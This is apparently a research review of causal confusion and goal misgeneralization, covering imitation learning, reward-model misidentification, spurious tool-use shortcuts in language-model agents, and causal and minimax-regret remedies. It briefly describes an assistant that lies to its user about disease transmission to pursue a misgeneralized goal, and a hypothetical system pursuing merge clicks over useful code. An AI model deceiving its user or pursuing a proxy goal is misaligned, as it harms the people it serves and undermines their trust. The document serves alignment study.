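A large model observes far more than people's clothes, so it may be able to infer the weather. Suppose people in the sunnier town buy sunscreen with probability 0.9 when it is sunny and 0.1 when it isn't. Among those who bought it, the probability of ice cream is 0.878 with shorts and 0.654 without, so the misleading difference between the two groups falls from 0.48 to 0.22. With enough such clues, the difference would approach zero. This is the situation Spencer and colleagues described in imitation learning, in which nothing relevant is hidden. The second premise is therefore a matter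 of degree and weakens as models receive richer inputs.

Models also learn about causality from text that reports experiments. A model that predicts the results of clinical trials learns what happened when doctors assigned treatments at random. People, too, learn most of their science from books rather than from their own experiments. The usual reply is that a model may state causal facts correctly without using them when it acts.

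Another objection is that a large model may learn the true structure if training favors compact solutions, because that structure takes fewer numbers to describe. Without the weather, a model needs three probabilities per town to describe how shorts and ice cream are related. With the weather, it needs four that hold everywhere, plus one per town for how often it is sunny, so 100 towns take 104 numbers instead of 300. But a model with the true structure would still predict a 0.74 probability of ice cream for people in shorts, since that is the right prediction when it can't see the weather. Training on prediction alone doesn't show whether the model would answer differently when deciding whether to hand out shorts.

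Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of data, could correct the model before or during use, depending on the kind. If developers train the model to predict records from the cloudier town, it will replace 0.74 with 0.50 and still learn nothing about the effect of shorts. It will learn that shorts make no difference to sales if it hands them out and learns from the sales that follow.

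Another method takes less compute: retraining only the network's last layer on data where the misleading correlation is absent. This works if the network already represents the right feature but gives it too little weight. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied might meet this condition, since it had channels that tracked the cheese. The CoinRun agent might not, because Trinh and colleagues concluded that its internal state did not represent the coin. A model with broad pretraining is more likely to represent the relevant feature, so this objection is stronger for language models than for game-playing agents.

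Finally, some critics consider causal confusion more a problem of capability than of alignment. They argue that developers have commercial reasons to fix it, and that a system that misunderstood much of the world would hardly be superintelligent. Defenders of the argument answer that a system could become very capable while misunderstanding the concepts people use to express their goals.

The critics may be right about causal confusion, but that offers little reassurance about goal misgeneralization. In the scheduling example from Shah and colleagues, the assistant knows that its user would prefer a video call during the pandemic. It tries to talk her into meeting at a restaurant anyway, and falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. Better causal knowledge would make this assistant more persuasive without correcting its goal.

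### Evidence from reward models

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether plentiful data prevents causal confusion in reward models. They trained small networks on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of simulated robot runs, using a known reward function to decide which run was better. They then trained some robots to maximize the networks' learned reward and others to maximize the known reward function.

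| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the robots trained on it than for the more successful robots. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded runs. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a shorter distance between them, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head.

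Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was a cause of the true reward, and the network had used that input in the wrong way. Hidden causes greatly reduced performance, as the 2022 argument would predict. When the reward model could not observe the food, feeding success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent, although a robot with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0 percent of the time when trained on the true reward. For itch scratching, neither more comparisons nor a larger network solved the problem.

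These networks had two hidden layers and no pretraining, so the results are weak evidence about models pretrained on much of the internet. Tien and colleagues also distinguish the failure they studied from goal misgeneralization, in which the true reward is present throughout training. Their robots did what the learned reward encouraged, and the fault was in the reward model.

### Evidence from language-model agents

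The first premise no longer describes how developers train leading models. Brown and Young note that training now typically includes text prediction, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, and notes that tasks with easily checked answers are natural targets for reinforcement learning. A model that learns from the consequences of its own actions could in principle discover that some correlations are useless, but only if relying on them reduces its reward.

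*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can learn to rely on a spurious cue when training does little to discourage it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on 500 factual questions, which usually called for a web search, and 500 math problems, which usually called for running code. In one version, every factual question carried a tag that looked like a web index label. The researchers then added the tag to grade-school math problems, where searching didn't help. The agent searched the web in 40.1 percent of these problems with the tag and 0.9 percent without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. Before training, the difference was 0.1 points.

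The agent's accuracy on these problems was 83.0 percent with the tag and 84.4 percent without it, so rewarding correct answers would have done little to discourage the searches. A different cue lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

The agent learned to respond to cues with unnecessary searches even as its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent during training. Its accuracy on math stayed below 50 percent, and attaching cues that looked like computer code to math problems produced no comparable habit of running code unnecessarily. Yang and colleagues infer that an agent forms such a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-like cues attached to factual questions increased unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.

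With one of the search cues, the shortcut was clear when at least 80 percent of the training questions with that cue were factual, and mostly absent at 70 percent. The exact threshold is uncertain because each condition had only one training run. Penalizing tool calls that a second model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the shortcut.

Adding the tag to a question is an intervention, and the result clearly shows the agent responding to something that has no bearing on whether a search is useful. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the agent may still have been trying to answer the question. In the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, that makes this a shortcut in the agent's policy. The model was also small by current standards, and the researchers created the correlation themselves.

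*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested somewhat larger models, and its benchmark includes hidden confounders of the kind the second premise requires. The researchers gave three language models four memory systems, which store records of past interactions and retrieve them for later decisions. In a household task, for instance, the type of chore can determine both which memories the agent retrieves and which action is correct, so the two correlate even if the memory is irrelevant. One memory system raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on ordinary household tasks from 51.9 to 86.2 percent, but it also raised the rate of spurious reasoning from 7.3 to 77.4 percent on tasks designed to contain a hidden confounder.

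The researchers report that hidden confounding was the worst kind of spurious pattern in most of their results. But when Qwen worked on a shopping task, patterns created by selective storage of memories misled it more often, whichever memory system it used. The benchmark consists of cases chosen to trigger these errors, so it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use. It does show that a change that makes an agent more capable can also make it rely more on misleading correlations.

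The strongest evidence against the argument's prediction of incompetence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes fast progress in abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), task length doubled every four months in METR's original results, and an update with much longer tasks finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models that complete long tasks have to cope with situations that their own actions create, so any remaining causal confusion has not prevented them from becoming very competent at this kind of work.

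Models do less well where success is hard to check. Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Causal confusion could contribute, but so could the difficulty of applying reinforcement learning to work that cannot be scored automatically.

These measurements also assess competence rather than goals. The imagined software system whose goal is to get people to click "merge" would do as well on them as one whose goal is to write useful code, as long as useful code remained the best way to get clicks.

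## Causal remedies compared with other remedies

If a brake light almost always accompanies braking, or a coin is always next to a wall, the training data contain little or no information to distinguish them. Any remedy has to get that information elsewhere. Causal remedies use it to identify which inputs are causes, while other remedies change the training or supervision and let the network learn which inputs to rely on.

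### Searching for the right causal graph

The method de Haan and colleagues proposed in 2019 starts from an input with n separate features. Each feature either causes the expert's action or does not, so there are 2^n possible causal graphs. In the brake-light car example, with one feature for the pedestrian and one for the light, there are four: the driver responds to both, to the pedestrian only, to the light only, or to neither. With 30 features there are more than a billion graphs, too many to train a separate policy for each.

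The researchers therefore train one network to cover all the possible causal graphs. For each training example, the algorithm draws a random list G of n ones and zeros, one for each feature. It blanks out every feature marked 0 and gives the network the remaining features together with G. The network learns to predict the expert's action from those features. When G is set to a particular list, the network acts as the policy for the corresponding graph.

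Recorded demonstrations may not reveal which graph is right. A standard statistical test checks whether a feature still helps to predict the action once the previous observation and action are known. Given that information in MountainCar, the two true causes shared only 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information with the action, while the nuisance variable shared 0.027. By this test, none of them would count as a cause, because the car's present state follows from its previous state and action and so adds nothing new. The method therefore needs interventions, and there are two ways to make them.

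One way to choose among causal graphs is to run their policies. In each trial, the algorithm samples a graph, runs its policy for an episode and records the total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each feature adds to the reward, and later trials include the helpful features more often. Suppose the car earns 10 with the pedestrian feature alone, 4 with both the pedestrian and the light, and 0 otherwise. Including the pedestrian raises the reward by 7 on average and including the light lowers it by 3, so the search keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. With 30 features, the regression estimates 30 weights instead of a separate reward for each of about a billion graphs. However, it cannot represent features that help only in combination.

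The other way is to ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. The algorithm finds these among the situations it collects by running a mixture of the policies. It then favors the graphs whose policies best match the expert's answers.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the graph search identified the correct graph by running the policies, and within tens of episodes its reward approached that of policies trained without the misleading input. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an imitator to act in ways that are hard to distinguish from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper. The graph search had an advantage in this comparison because it uses the reward from each episode, while GAIL needs only demonstrations and practice. GAIL also learned about equally well with and without the misleading input, so it avoided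 causal confusion without identifying any causes. But it never did better than chance in the Atari games. The graph search improved on the confounded policy in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched a policy trained without the misleading symbol.

Asking the expert also identified the correct graph in MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert repeatedly labels situations the learner has reached. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. But expert queries were ineffective in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

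The search also depends on disentangled inputs, in which each feature represents a single factor. To test this, the researchers rotated MountainCar's three input numbers so that each one mixed causes with the nuisance variable. This lowered the reward from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes of running policies, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries. For the Atari games, they had to train another network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each screen into 30 or 50 roughly disentangled numbers. Using these numbers lowered performance somewhat even without the misleading symbol.

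### Later methods for imitation

Pfrommer and colleagues found a way to test for causes without rewards or expert queries. They start each demonstration from a randomly chosen state. A feature that displays the previous action cannot depend on this state at the first moment, because nothing has happened yet to link them. Their algorithm keeps a feature only if it depends on some part of the starting state that also predicts the expert's next few actions, and masks the rest. They prove that, with unlimited demonstrations and an expert who uses only information about the state, the algorithm will not mask a true cause.

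Pfrommer and colleagues tested their method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a jointed arm. In both, it did much better than plain cloning and came close to the results of masking the misleading feature by hand. The method still needs disentangled features, and they attribute the remaining gap in the arm task to imperfect disentanglement.

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses an expert's gaze to guide the network's attention, without inferring any causes. The researchers record where the expert looks while playing or driving, and penalize the network during training when its internal activity is concentrated elsewhere in the image. The method relies on the assumption that misleading features do not affect the expert's gaze, which the researchers acknowledge is not always true.

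Banayeeanzade and colleagues' gaze method improved on plain cloning by an average of 27.1 percent across 15 Atari games with the previous action shown on screen. The gain was 13.0 percent without the added symbol, so part of the benefit may be unrelated to the symbol. Gaze also recovered only part of the lost performance. In Q*bert, cloning scored 8,646 on the ordinary screen and 3,597 with the symbol, and adding gaze raised the confounded score to 5,840. The researchers did not design the method for the failure Wen and colleagues studied, in which policies copy their own past actions from a history of observations.

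### Causal proposals for goals and language models

Langosco and colleagues suggested invariant prediction as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. Sunshine affects ice cream purchases the same way in both of the towns described earlier, but the link between shorts and ice cream differs. A learner that keeps only the stable relationship will rely on the sun and ignore the shorts.

Invariant prediction fails if the records leave out the weather, because no stable relationship is left to learn. Ignoring clothes does not help, since the overall share of people who buy ice cream also differs between the towns (0.50 and 0.26). Invariant prediction also needs environments that differ in the right way. If the coin is next to the wall in all of them, "touching the coin brings reward" and "reaching the wall brings reward" are equally stable.

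Causal representation learning aims to discover causal variables and their relations from raw data such as pixels. If it worked well, it would remove the need for ready-made features. Some alignment researchers have proposed using it to model human preferences. The system would request demonstrations in situations designed to separate features that usually occur together. These researchers acknowledge that finding causal relations is hard even when the variables are known. A system could also learn what people prefer and still not pursue it.

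Gui and Ji (2025) apply a causal idea to language models in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*. A model may answer a logic question from its associations with the events mentioned, such as smoking and lung cancer, instead of from the logic. Gui and Ji use a second model to replace each event with a randomly chosen letter, both in fine-tuning and in use. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 logic questions and tested it on three kinds of question.

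| Accuracy after fine-tuning on answers only | Familiar events | Swapped events | Nonsense names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 99.75% | 61.50% | 71.25% |
| Letters in place of events | 89.00% | 83.75% | 88.75% |

The replacement made the model much more robust but lowered its performance on familiar events by almost 11 points. When the researchers used 90 percent of the data for fine-tuning, the drop shrank to less than 1 point. Gui and Ji remove names they already know are irrelevant to the logic, so the method does not discover causes. They tested it on reasoning, not on goals. Applied to goals, the same step could do harm, because replacing "coin" and "wall" with random letters would hide the distinction that designers want the agent to learn.

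### What a causal model leaves open

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem that appears to favor causal remedies. They consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. The agent's regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best available. The distribution shifts are interventions that change a variable without regard to the others, or random mixtures of such interventions. If the agent's decisions are optimal under all these shifts, then for almost all tasks one can use those decisions to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the payoff. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors roughly proportional to the regret.

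In the town that is sunny a fifth of the time, 26 percent of people buy ice cream. An agent that cannot see the weather bets on whether the next person will buy ice cream. Experimenters tell it that they will make the purchase happen with probability q and otherwise leave it to chance. The best bet changes from no to yes once q passes about 0.32, because q + (1 − q) × 0.26 then exceeds 0.5. Anyone who sees the agent switch at that value can calculate the 26 percent from it.

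Now the experimenters also choose the person's clothes. The best switching point stays at 0.32, because shorts have no effect on buying ice cream. An agent that relied on the correlation would switch as soon as q rose above 0 for people put in shorts, and at about 0.41 for everyone else. It would lose bets in both cases. An agent that always bets correctly has therefore learned that shorts are not a cause.

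The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must have low regret under shifts to every variable that influences the payoff, and it must know which shift has occurred. Its decision must not affect the environment on which the payoff depends. This last condition excludes games such as CoinRun, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them. The theorem also gives no training method, and an agent cannot learn the causal model from training data that do not determine that model.

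Above all, the theorem does not determine the agent's goal. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is enough to find good decisions for any payoff that depends on the variables in the model. The same model would therefore serve an agent that pursues coins and one that pursues the end wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning by Ngo and colleagues (2024) that making an agent's capabilities more robust without preventing goal misgeneralization could make outcomes worse, because the agent would apply them to the wrong goal. A better causal model could make outcomes worse in the same way.

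*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do change the environment. These agents fully observe it and receive their goals as instructions, such as reaching one state and then another. Suppose an agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its success rate on each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability P of each outcome of each action to within √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For an outcome with a probability of one half and a δ of 0.1, this is about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no model of these probabilities.

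If this holds for practical systems, developers who train agents to follow long and varied instructions will produce world models whether or not they use causal methods. That weakens the case for treating a world model as a safety measure in itself. The model in the 2025 theorem contains less causal knowledge than the one in the 2024 theorem. It predicts what follows each action, but it need not represent which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

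The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent pursues the goal it is given, an assumption that fails in goal misgeneralization. Inferring a goal from behavior is a separate problem. Richens and colleagues note that it requires a model of the environment, and that behavior fully determines the goal only if one knows how the agent acts in several environments. An observer who had seen only CoinRun levels with the coin at the wall could not tell whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the wall.

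### More varied training, minimax regret and mentors

The simplest alternative to a causal method is to vary the training environments. Randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure, but the designers had to know that the position mattered.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested minimax regret training, which looks for such variations automatically. A second algorithm, the adversary, selects the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and the policy trains on those. If a policy loses 1 point in 1 level out of 20, its average reward falls by only 0.05, so ordinary training may not correct the error. The adversary would select that level every time, and the loss would be 1.

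The researchers prove that if a policy's worst expected regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its expected reward will be within ε of the best possible for any later mix of the same levels. When policies can observe which level they are in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable worst expected regret is zero. A policy within ε of that therefore has regret of at most ε in each level, and so in any mix of them. The guarantee is weaker if the policy cannot observe the whole level.

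In practice the adversary has to find the worst levels and estimate the regret in each. The simpler version tested stores high-regret levels and trains on them again, and the more advanced version also edits them to create new ones. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, every version learned the intended goal when 1 percent of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere, while ordinary training needed about 10 percent. When the researchers supplied the exact best reward for each level, the more advanced version was robust in all three tasks, even when the goals diverged in only 1 level in 100,000.

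Without the exact figures, the same version did worse than ordinary training on the task with keys and chests. This version estimated the best possible reward in each level from the highest reward the agent had ever earned there. Agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates for those levels were too low and the adversary overlooked the levels that mattered.

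Designers do not need to know the proxy goal or which levels would expose it, but the method requires that training can include those levels and that the reward is correct in them. In Shah and colleagues' scheduling assistant example, the simulator would have to be able to produce a pandemic, and the designers would have to reward the right choice when it did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases.

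If no revealing level is available before deployment, an agent could ask for help when it meets one. Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent hand control to a mentor, a second agent trained with the coin in random places. The agent asked either when it was uncertain what to do or when an anomaly detector flagged the screen or the agent's internal features as unusual. The agent collected more coins with any of these methods than with no help. But asking at random moments worked better than relying on the agent's uncertainty, and about as well as the anomaly detector. When it relied on uncertainty, the agent usually asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. An agent that has confidently learned the wrong goal may have no reason to be uncertain when help would matter.

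The table compares what each remedy assumes.

| Remedy | Identifies causes? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Graph search | Yes | Disentangled features, and a reward or an expert to consult |
| Random starting states | Yes, but may keep some spurious features | Disentangled features, and control over how demonstrations begin |
| Gaze training | No | Experts look at what they act on |
| Invariant prediction | Indirectly | Environments in which only the misleading relationships change |
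| Causal representation learning | Yes | Data or experiments that determine the causal variables |
| Letters in place of events | No | The names are irrelevant to the right answer |
| More varied training | No | Designers know what to vary |
| Minimax regret | No | Training can include the revealing levels, with correct rewards |
| Asking a mentor | No | A mentor who knows the intended goal, and an agent that asks in time |

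### Whether the difference is one of vocabulary

Placing the coin at random during training is an intervention. Richens and Everitt count moving objects in reinforcement learning environments among their interventions, and cite Shah and colleagues for the example. Gui and Ji note that learning from sufficiently random data can approximate a randomized experiment. An adversary that moves the cheese out of the corner makes the same kind of change, but chooses it to increase regret. If minimax regret training worked over a wide enough range of levels, and if the 2024 theorem extends to games, the agent would learn a causal model even though nobody had set out to teach it one.

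The graph search produces a list of causes that people can inspect, whereas minimax regret training produces only a policy. In Pong, de Haan and colleagues replaced the features that the search had classified as irrelevant with random values and reconstructed the screen. The ball and paddles stayed the same, while the symbol for the previous action changed or became unreadable.

The remedies can also lead to different behavior. In the mazes with keys and chests, a search for causes would rightly keep the keys as an input, but the agent could still collect too many keys. Minimax regret can correct this because it trains the agent in situations where it loses reward, whatever the reason.
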